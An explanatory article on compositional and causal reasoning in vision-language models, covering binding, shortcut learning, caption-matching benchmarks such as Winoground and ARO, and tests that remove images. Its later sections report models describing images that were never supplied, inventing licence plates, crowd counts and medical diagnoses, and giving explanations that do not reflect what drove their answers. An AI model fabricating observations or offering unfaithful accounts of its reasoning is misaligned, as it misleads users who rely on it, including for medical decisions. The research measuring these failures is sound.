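# Compositional and causal reasoning in vision-language models

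## What compositional and causal reasoning mean here

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, or a score for how well an image and a text match. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about medical scans and, with some additions, drive cars. Most of these uses require two abilities. Compositional reasoning means representing a scene as objects, attributes and relations, and handling new combinations of them correctly. Relevance identification means picking out the parts of the input that the right answer depends on.

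In people, compositional and causal reasoning usually occur together. Someone who can describe a street in detail can normally also tell which part of it matters to a driver, so a good description is taken as evidence of both abilities. That inference needs checking for VLMs, which is the aim of much of the research on "causal reasoning" in these models.

### How a VLM works

Most current VLMs that write text have an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The projector, a small network, maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then receives the projected patches and the question as one long sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole thing as

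$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $f$ the language model. The term $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ stands for the word vectors of the question, and the semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The language model handles the patches much as it handles words. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors simply go into the context like the embedding of any other token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

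The design became common with LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). LLaVA's projector was a single matrix, and projectors are still small. Lee and colleagues connected a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model, by training only a 50-million-parameter projector. More often, developers train the projector first and then train it together with the encoder and language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that updates only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then a stage that updates all three parts, on about a trillion.

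Inside the language model, attention mixes information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a weight for every token before it, then adds up their information in proportion to the weights. A model about to output "brake" can therefore draw on the patches that show a pedestrian, the patches that show the road surface, the wording of the question, or hardly anything in the image. The last case is common enough that tests need to control for it. The language model has a prior, meaning expectations learned from training data before it receives any image, and the prior alone can answer many questions. Lee and colleagues ran their tests with and without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while guessing would give 12.2%.

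CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image and a text match and does not generate text. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector for their whole input, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. Contrastive training on batches of captioned images adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training on 400 million image-text pairs and reports a fourfold gain in efficiency from replacing caption prediction with this objective.

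Contrastive training may leave a model weak at representing how objects relate. To match a picture with the right caption in a batch of unrelated ones, the model usually only has to detect a dog and a frisbee, and rarely has to work out who is chasing what. Generative VLMs may inherit this weakness because their image encoders often come from contrastive models. LLaVA, for example, took its encoder from CLIP.

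### Parts, and which parts belong together

Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Explain Before You Answer*, a survey of the field, ground compositional reasoning in an old principle from the study of language: the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts. The practical test is recombination. A model that has met red cars and blue buses in training should cope with a blue car. (Ke and colleagues mostly survey systems that write out intermediate steps. The ability itself doesn't require that, and many experiments test it from final answers alone.)

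Binding is keeping track of which attribute goes with which object in a scene. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) uses the standard illustration, which compares a picture of a red square and a blue circle with one of a blue square and a red circle. Both pictures contain the same colors and shapes, so listing those is not enough to tell them apart.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, turn this into a quantity. Let $F$ record which features occur anywhere in the scene, let $O$ record which objects occur, each object being a particular combination of features, and let $Z$ be the model's internal representation. The binding information in $Z$, over and above what it holds about features, is

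$$I(O; Z \mid F) = I(O; Z) - I(F; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the square-and-circle case $F$ is identical for the two pictures. If they are equally likely, knowing $F$ leaves exactly one bit open, and a representation that holds only a list of features supplies none of it.

Huang and colleagues then estimated the quantity in vision transformers, the usual type of image encoder, using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states to test what information they contain. The single token that summarises the image held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch tokens held nearly all of it. CLIP's transformer encoders use one such summary vector to compare an image with a caption, whereas a generative VLM passes the patch tokens on, so one would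 expect generative models to bind better.

VLMs still make binding errors. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a VLM's descriptions got steadily worse as more objects in the scene shared features. They also cite a case where a model describing a grid of shapes merged two neighbouring cells and reported a triangle with an X inside it. The problem seems at least partly fixable. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to give the coordinates of objects one at a time eliminated the binding errors on their new tasks. But a probe can recover information that the model doesn't use in its answer, which raises the question of what causes the answer.

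### What "causal" refers to

Papers on causal reasoning in VLMs measure several different things under that name. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a wet street with a pedestrian in the road.

The correct action depends on the pedestrian in the photograph and not on the colour of the parked cars. This is a fact about the task, so it holds whichever model is driving.

Only experiments on a particular model can show which facts change its output, and these may be facts about the parked cars.

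Causal reasoning can also mean working out what caused what in a scene, for example that rain wet the road or that a green signal led a pedestrian to cross. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) treats each image as a graph of objects linked by visible physical interactions and asks, for example, what must be in place for an object to hang where it does. *CausalVLBench* (2025) likewise has models infer causal structure from images and predict counterfactual outcomes. A model could do well on questions like these while an irrelevant cue drives its own decisions, because answering questions about causes is a different skill from basing answers on the right evidence.

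A part of the input is decision-relevant if changing it while the rest stays fixed changes the correct answer or action. If two pedestrians stand in the road, removing either one leaves "brake" correct, so neither person is decision-relevant alone. The relevant input is the fact that somebody is in the road. The same problem arises in *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) with a car that a model can identify by its headlights, tyres or windscreen. If the headlights are removed, "car" is still correct because the remaining parts are enough to identify it.

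The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. Association questions are about what observing one thing tells you about another. Intervention questions are about what happens if someone sets the first thing to a given value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened, given what did happen, if something had been different. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the step from association to intervention with a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. The probability $p(\text{slippery} \mid \text{sprinkler on})$ describes days when the sprinkler was running. Those days may cluster in one season, so the probability also reflects the season's effect on the pavement. The probability $p(\text{slippery} \mid do(\text{sprinkler on}))$ describes what follows when someone turns the sprinkler on, whatever the time of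 year. In general, observational data alone are not enough to determine this second probability.

Such questions are unusually easy to study in a trained model, because an experimenter can run it again on an edited image and keep everything else identical. With random sampling switched off, the experimenter can answer both the intervention question and the counterfactual question for that image with the same rerun. Researchers call the edited image a counterfactual image.

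Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, worked out what it means for something in an image to cause a behaviour. They define a visual manipulation, written $man(I=i)$, as changing the pixels to image $i$ while leaving the world behind the picture as it was. Two images $i$ and $j$ fall in the same causal class for a behaviour $T$ when

$$P(T \mid man(I=i)) = P(T \mid man(I=j)),$$

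and the visual cause of $T$ is the feature whose value tells you which class an image is in. Put plainly, it is the feature of the image whose manipulation changes the target behaviour.

Chalupka and colleagues use black bars in images as their running example. A hidden switch makes a vertical bar appear and, separately, makes the behaviour more likely. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely by being in the image. The two bars predict the behaviour equally well in the recorded data, but only adding a horizontal bar to an image changes the behaviour, because adding a vertical bar leaves the switch as it was. They call the vertical bar a spurious correlate and compare it to a barometer, which predicts the weather very well but doesn't affect it.

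The definition covers any behaviour that responds to images, so it applies both to the person who supplied the training labels and to the model trained on them. The visual cause of a careful driver's braking is a pedestrian in the road, but for a model trained on that driver's record, it is whatever feature the model's output responds to. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training or test data but does not determine it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In Chalupka's terms, a model has taken a shortcut when a spurious correlate of the labels has become the visual cause of its output.

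### The pedestrian and the wet road

Suppose the correct action is to brake if and only if a pedestrian is in the road (A). Suppose also that most of the pedestrians in the training images were filmed on rainy days, so that A and "the road is wet" (B) are both true or both false in 95% of the images. Out of 1,000 images, 475 show a pedestrian on a wet road, 475 an empty dry road, 25 a pedestrian on a dry road, and 25 an empty wet road.

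A model that brakes whenever the tarmac is wet gets 950 of the 1,000 images right but fails on all 50 where A and B disagree. It may still describe all 1,000 scenes perfectly, including the pedestrian, because the description and the decision need not depend on the same image patches.

Two edits expose it. First change A alone: erase the pedestrian, or paint one in, and leave the road surface as it was. The correct action flips every time, and the wet-road model's decision never does. Then change B alone, drying the wet roads and wetting the dry ones. Now the correct action never changes and the model's decision changes every time. Selectivity is the difference between the two rates:

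$$\text{selectivity} = \Pr(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{A changed}) - \Pr(\text{decision changes} \mid \text{B changed})$$

Here is how some simple rules fare on the same 1,000 images.

| Rule the model follows | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy where A and B disagree | Decisions changed by editing A | Decisions changed by editing B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if there is a pedestrian | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | +1 |
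| Brake if the road is wet | 95% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Brake if either holds | 97.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Brake only if both hold | 97.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always brake | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The mixed rules are probably closer to what a trained network learns than the pure ones. Both score 97.5% and have no selectivity. Although one brakes for puddles and the other drives into pedestrians on dry days, their results are the same in every column.

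A selectivity of zero can mean that A and B change the decision equally often or that neither changes it, which is a reason to report both rates. Selectivity also ignores direction, so a model that brakes only when the road is empty would score +1. The average treatment effect, the usual measure of a cause's effect, keeps the sign. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük et al., 2025) gives it as $E[Y \mid do(X=1)] - E[Y \mid do(X=0)]$. If $Y$ is braking and $X$ is the presence of the pedestrian, the effect is +1 for the right rule and −1 for the reversed one.

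Real photographs add a further problem, which is that editing software disturbs more than it should. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control for this. An image editor redrew 500 pictures with instructions to preserve their content, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, changed its top answer on 3.6% of them anyway. When the editor removed an object the figure was 9.4%. (Both figures are for answers given before any explanation.)

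The same work also includes a measure roughly similar to selectivity. Removing an object related to the question shifted Qwen3.5-9B's answer probabilities more than removing an unrelated one did. The difference was between 0.06 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset and the prompt. This is modest evidence that the model responds more to what matters, but another model decided which objects were related, and "related to the question" is a looser standard than decision-relevant. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) makes the stricter comparison on accident videos, masking objects that caused the accident and objects that didn't.

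### Why accuracy and explanations don't settle it

Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut usually works on them too. On 100 new images from the same rainy-day collection, the wet-road model would make about five mistakes, and an examiner would have no particular reason to connect them with puddles. For this reason, *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* (Pratama, Han and Ding, 2026) scores relevance separately from accuracy. A test set containing only cases where A and B disagree would be better at exposing the shortcut, but someone would have to suspect B before they could build it.

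Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably solve this problem, because the explanation is another output and can have causes of its own. The wet-road model brakes on 500 of the 1,000 training images, and 475 of those show a pedestrian. If it always explained its braking with "there is a pedestrian in the road", that statement would be true of 95% of the images where it braked, but it would never be the reason the model braked. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

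*Counterfactual Tests* compared the objects that models mentioned in their explanations with the objects whose removal shifted their answers, using eight open models of up to 38 billion parameters. The prompts told the models to mention only objects relevant to the decision, so a model that did this would mention the objects whose removal shifted its answer most. When the explanation came before the answer, the correlation between whether an object was mentioned and how much its removal shifted the answer averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. When the explanation came after, the averages were 0.30 and 0.26. The explanations therefore carry only a little information about which objects affected the answer.

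Ding and colleagues edit the part of a picture that a model cited as evidence, then ask the question again. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. When they replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, did best of the six models they tested. Its answer and explanation both fitted the edited picture about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemma3-27B, which came last. A model could as easily fail by misperceiving the edit as by ignoring it, so these scores mix the two abilities.

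Distinguishing compositional from causal reasoning takes two measurements on the same images: whether the model can report A correctly, and whether its decision changes when A does. The wet-road model reports A correctly, but its decision doesn't change with A. A model can also have the opposite problem. Suppose its braking depends entirely, as it should, on where it represents the pedestrian as standing, and it is given an image of a cyclist in the road and a pedestrian on the pavement. If it binds the positions the wrong way round, it will brake even under a rule to brake only for pedestrians in the road. Retraining this model on images where wet roads and pedestrians are uncorrelated would not fix its error, and better binding would not fix the wet-road model's.

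## Matching images to captions made of the same words

A common test of binding gives a model two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model that only detects which things are present can't match the captions to the pictures. For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four expert annotators put together 400 such tests by hand. In one, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug".

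A model gives each pair of caption $c$ and image $i$ a matching score $s(c,i)$. If $c_0$ describes $i_0$ and $c_1$ describes $i_1$, the model can pass in three ways.

| Measure | What has to hold | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Text score (right caption for each image) | $s(c_0,i_0) > s(c_1,i_0)$ and $s(c_1,i_1) > s(c_0,i_1)$ | 25% |
| Image score (right image for each caption) | $s(c_0,i_0) > s(c_0,i_1)$ and $s(c_1,i_1) > s(c_1,i_0)$ | 25% |
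| Group score | all four of these | 16.7% |

Random scoring gets 25% on the text score and 25% on the image score, because each requires two comparisons to come out right. The group score requires the two correct pairings to have the two highest of the four scores, which happens at random one time in six, or about 16.7%. *Winoground* uses this figure, but *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) gives about 6.3%, which would be right if the four comparisons were independent. A model with a group score of 8% is therefore above chance by the 6.3% baseline but far below it by the 16.7% baseline.

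CLIP did score 8%. It got 30.75% on text and 10.5% on images, and the best group score of any model in the study was 14.5%. Human raters reached 89.5% on text, 88.5% on images and 85.5% on groups. They saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether the two matched, and Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better with all four in view. (Some of the examples need more than composition. One caption reads "it starts with Z and ends with A", and the picture is of a zebra.)

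### Why training rarely rewards word order

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), has more than 50,000 cases. In the attribute and relation parts, the model gets one image and two captions, one true and one with two elements swapped, so guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs. Given an image of a horse eating grass, BLIP assigned 81% probability to the caption "the grass is eating the horse".

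In a bag-of-words model, the score depends on which words the caption contains and hardly at all on their order. Such a model can still be very good at retrieval, finding the right caption for an image in a large collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, and most models lost only a little accuracy. Accuracy also fell only a little when they cut the images into pieces and shuffled the pieces.

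CLIP's training task is itself a kind of retrieval. For image $i_k$ in a batch of captioned images, the loss is

$$L_k = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(c_k,i_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(c_j,i_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. (A matching term does the same for each caption over all the images.) The loss is close to zero once the true caption scores well above the others, and in a batch of unrelated captions, detecting the right objects is usually enough for that. For a picture of a horse eating grass, word order would affect the loss only if the batch also contained a caption about grass eating a horse, and people rarely upload that picture.

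*CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) tested whether larger batches, which are more likely to contain captions with nearly the same words, improve binding. The experiments used small CLIP-style models and pictures of digits that varied in attributes such as colour, size and rotation. Like real captions, the captions mentioned few objects and mostly described whatever stood out. Raising both the batch size and the model size increased binding accuracy for colour from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 55%. Accuracy was highest for rotation, at 74%. The same architecture reached nearly 100% on data designed to require binding, so it is capable of learning it.

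### Counting the total instead

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score makes models look worse than they are. Their alternative, the group matching score, counts a group as correct if the right pairing has a higher total than the swapped one:

$$s(c_0,i_0)+s(c_1,i_1) > s(c_0,i_1)+s(c_1,i_0)$$

Suppose a model produces these scores:

| | Image $i_0$ | Image $i_1$ |
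|---|---|---|
| Caption $c_0$ | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Caption $c_1$ | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The correct pairing totals 1.65 and the swapped one 1.50, so the group matching score is 1. The text score is also 1, because each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other (0.90 against 0.80, and 0.75 against 0.70). But $c_1$ scores higher with the wrong image (0.80) than with its own (0.75), so the image score is 0, which makes the group score 0 too.

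The problem here is that $i_0$ scores higher than $i_1$ with either caption. Let $m$ be a quarter of the difference between the two totals, $a$ half the difference between the two images' average scores, and $b$ half the difference between the two captions' average scores. The text score is 1 when $m > |b|$, the image score is 1 when $m > |a|$, and the group score is 1 when both hold. The group matching score is 1 whenever $m > 0$. In the example, $m = 0.0375$, $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.0125$.

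When a contrastive model fails to match each caption to the right image, the usual reason is that one image scores higher with both captions. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) reports that in about 60% of image-score failures on Winoground, the right pairing already had the higher total, and the model failed only because of an offset between the two images. Anudeep and Poddar removed the offset by projecting each image vector away from the mean of the two caption vectors, which makes an image's score for one caption exactly minus its score for the other. The model's choice of caption for each image stays the same, and the group score becomes equal to the original text score. For one version of CLIP, the group score rose from 9% to 31%.

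The offset explains why contrastive models scored below chance. This does not mean they are good at the task, since random guessing would get 25% after the same correction.

Here are the Winoground results from *Test-Time Matching*. SigLIP is a contrastive model similar to CLIP, and GPT-4.1 is a generative model OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4.1's matching score comes from the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes.

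| | Group score | Group matching score | Matching score after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% | 50% | – |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | 65.44% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | 72.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | – |
| Human raters | 85.50% | – | – |

For the last column, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own most confident image-caption pairings, without giving it any correct answers, and then repeated this with less and less confident pairings.

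Zhu and colleagues present GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground. But that is a matching score, while the human 85.5% is a group score, which is stricter. Any group that passes the group score also passes the matching score, so the human figure could not be lower under the matching score. On the group score, GPT-4.1 is almost 16 points behind humans. Zhu and colleagues reply that fine-tuning a model on whichever pairing has the higher total turns each correct match into a full group score. That's true, but the human raters had no equivalent chance to compare both images and both captions together and choose one pairing.

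The higher chance level, 50%, also raises matching scores. If a model could solve some groups and guessed on the rest, a matching score of 67% would mean that it could solve 34% of the groups. Under the same assumption, GPT-4.1 could solve 83%.

Does the matching score reveal an ability, or does it supply information about the test? I think it does some of each.

The ability is real to the extent that the offset is unrelated to composition. The matching rule uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. In the example above, the model puts $c_1$ with the wrong image, and the rule moves it to the other image by elimination, since $c_0$ fits $i_0$ even better. A model looking at a single photograph has no such constraint. In the 2025 version of *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu and colleagues wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with the group score and called the gap between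 the two rules an "arbitrage opportunity". The 2026 version drops both phrases and calls the new rule a correction, which seems too strong.

Zhu and colleagues also tested models without the groups, by matching all of Winoground's images to all of its captions at once. SigLIP-B16 got 44.38%, far above chance with 800 captions to choose from. But a model that always found the right pair of captions and then chose between them at random would get 50%, so the result is little evidence about word order. ColorSwap, a similar benchmark in which the captions swap colour words, provides better evidence. SigLIP-B16 got 88% on it with or without the groups, which is too high to come from choosing at random within each pair.

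Some newer generative models are also much better at choosing captions than at choosing images. On *CompoSET* (2026), whose captions differ by a single edit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 64.5% on captions and 16% on images over 200 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5% on captions and 47% on images, with a group score of 42.5%.

### Familiar combinations

A model can also pass a same-words test by preferring the more familiar caption. One ARO case pairs "the black jacket and the blue sky" with "the blue jacket and the black sky", and blue skies are common in any training set. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), measured how much this shortcut could help, using COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the training data. On ARO's attribute test, the true captions overlapped with COCO's attribute-object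 combinations 79.8% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. Only 1.2% of the cases contained no combination found in COCO.

Peng and colleagues kept only the cases where either all or none of the combinations occur in COCO, so that familiarity no longer favoured the true caption. This changed the ranking of the models. They also built a synthetic test with known training data. Across nine versions of CLIP, accuracy was highest on combinations seen in training, lower on partly unseen ones, and lowest on entirely unseen ones. Results on two other benchmarks showed broadly the same drop, with more noise.

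This may help explain why the best CLIP-type model in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) scored 86.9% on ARO, while the models compared in that paper scored between 20% and 33% on Winoground.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) looked for the cause inside CLIP. They found that the vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's produces a vector that behaves like the one for the scene with the first object replaced by the second. CLIP therefore represents whole objects, not just a list of colours and shapes.

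CLIP's vector for a blue cube doesn't follow from "blue" and "cube" by any simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a description of each object's colour and shape, then tested them on objects left out of the training. With enough training examples, probes could read the right colours and shapes from the predicted vectors more than 80% of the time, but for image vectors they never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to learn each combination more or less separately. If the image and text encoders learn combinations in different ways, their vectors won't match for combinations that neither was trained on. That would fit the finding in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that image vectors and text vectors each contain information about which attributes belong to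 which object, but comparing the two doesn't use it. Small models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did generalise after training on enough combinations.

### Long captions and their parts

A model might fail on a complex caption because it can't recognise the parts, or because it can't handle them together. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called COMPASS to separate these two causes. They generated captions with up to 12 elements (objects, attributes and relations) from annotated photographs. The caption "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room ..." has five elements. For each element, they wrote a false caption that changes only that element, for example from "sofa" to "chair".

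In the composed condition, a model must score the true caption above all the false ones. In the decomposed condition, each element has its own short caption, such as "There is a sofa in the image", which the model must score above a false version. The model passes this condition only if it gets every element right. The integration gap is decomposed accuracy minus composed accuracy.

For captions with all three kinds of element, six of the seven models had gaps of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points. The seventh, CE-CLIP, whose training included false captions made to resemble the true ones, did 5.7 points better on the composed captions. Some gaps were larger for simpler captions, up to 17.6 points for OpenCLIP on captions with objects and relations.

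Accuracy fell much further than this as captions gained elements. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which had the largest gap among the seven models, it went from 25.1% with four elements to 8.6% with twelve on composed captions, and from 36.0% to 8.6% on decomposed ones. Part of this drop is expected, because the model has to get every comparison right and more comparisons mean more chances for an error. If the comparisons were independent, 36.0% with four elements would mean about 77% accuracy on each comparison, and 8.6% with twelve would mean about 82%. So the decomposed results don't show that individual elements get harder.

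A second experiment avoids this problem by always using four false captions that all change the same kind of element. Gandhi and colleagues estimated that, in captions with all three kinds, each additional attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.6 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, and each additional object lowered accuracy on objects by 1.8 to 3.6 points. Additional objects did not lower accuracy on attributes, and for several models they raised it. Caption length alone can't explain this, because additional objects also make a single changed word a smaller part of the caption. The models seem to have particular trouble with several elements of the same kind.

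The "integration gap" in COMPASS is weaker evidence about binding than its name suggests. The replacement word never names anything else in the annotated scene, so a bag-of-words model could reject "chair" just by finding no chair. Captions that rearrange the same words are a harder test. In *BindCLIP* (2026), unmodified CLIP correctly matched both arrangements of the same objects in only 4 of 410 pairs. All seven models tested in COMPASS rank captions by similarity, and generative models may fail differently.

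### From matching to deciding

Contrastive models recombine familiar parts poorly, and do worse when the combination is new. GPT-4.1 does much better, getting almost 70% of groups right under the strict rule. Peng and colleagues tested only versions of CLIP, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4.1's success depends on combinations that were common in its training data.

Even a perfect score would not show what a model bases its decisions on. For example, the wet-road model could match every street scene to its caption and still ignore the pedestrian when deciding whether to brake.

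Caption matching can't show whether a model can pick out what matters in a scene, because the test's designer has already done so. The two captions differ in one respect, and the model only has to check that difference against the picture. A driver has to find the relevant fact among the parked cars, puddles and people, and sometimes has to combine several facts. Matching also treats every stated fact alike. A caption that gets a parked car's colour wrong is as false as one that puts a pedestrian in the wrong place, but only the pedestrian's position should affect braking.

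## Answering questions about an image that was not supplied

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on an image is to remove the image and ask again. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford ran this test on frontier models from 2025, which usually answered as if the image were there. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes an image that nobody supplied and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish this from a hallucination, in which a model gets details of a real input wrong.

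The Phantom-0 test for mirages has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, number plates and satellite views. Each model received the questions without images. If a question would also have made sense on its own, the researchers added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies that did neither. It averaged more than 60% for the newer frontier models in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts often do, most rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

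The replies were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify a celestial object, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn, Gemini 3 Pro Mars and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among the most common answers. The prompts included a line falsely stating that one image was attached, to imitate the metadata a model receives with a real image. Without such a line, the companies' chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the same models did through their programming interfaces. Adding one made mirages more common in the apps.

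### How much accuracy survives

Phantom-0 can't show how often a mirage is correct, because its questions have no correct answers. For that, Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. They define

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

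The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones at the upper end.

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80% with images and 60% without, on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75%. Guessing alone would give 25%, and subtracting that from both figures leaves 35/55, or about 64%. The correction matters more for yes/no questions, the only kind this study used from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. On these, a model that gets 80% with images and can only guess without them has a mirage score of 50/80, or 62.5%, even though it gets no useful information from the text.

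The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks also told the models to select exactly one answer, so this part of the study measures how much the text reveals about the answers, not how readily a model makes things up. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same complication. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, it found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer.

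### A radiology test passed without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions about chest X-rays from text alone. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier VLMs in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that cited findings in the X-rays.

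The comparison favours the text-only model because it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. Presumably it learned which answers tend to go with which wordings. The result shows that a model can score highly on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray. Because of the text-only model's training, the result is not evidence that frontier models answer chest X-ray questions this way.

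Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silently leaving the image out, using GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. The model was less accurate on all three when the prompt asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 subjects, it did better when the image was silently left out in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

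They suggest that the model has two modes and picks up on hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it behaves as though it had an image. I'm not convinced that the experiment shows this, because the added instruction also asked for a guess and a written reason, and either request might lower accuracy by itself. Whatever the cause, asking a model to guess leads to an underestimate of how many questions it can answer from text alone.

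### Removing the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks. Each candidate model first answers every question without images. The evaluator then deletes any question that at least one model got right, and tests all the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. (An optional further step trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete.)

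With three models, B-Clean left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA. The first and last columns of figures below are the published accuracies. The other columns are calculated from the published counts, using a chance level of 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance | With images, after B-Clean |
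|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% | 72.8% |
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% | 52.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% | 39.1% |
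| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% | 23.2% |
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% | 15.4% |
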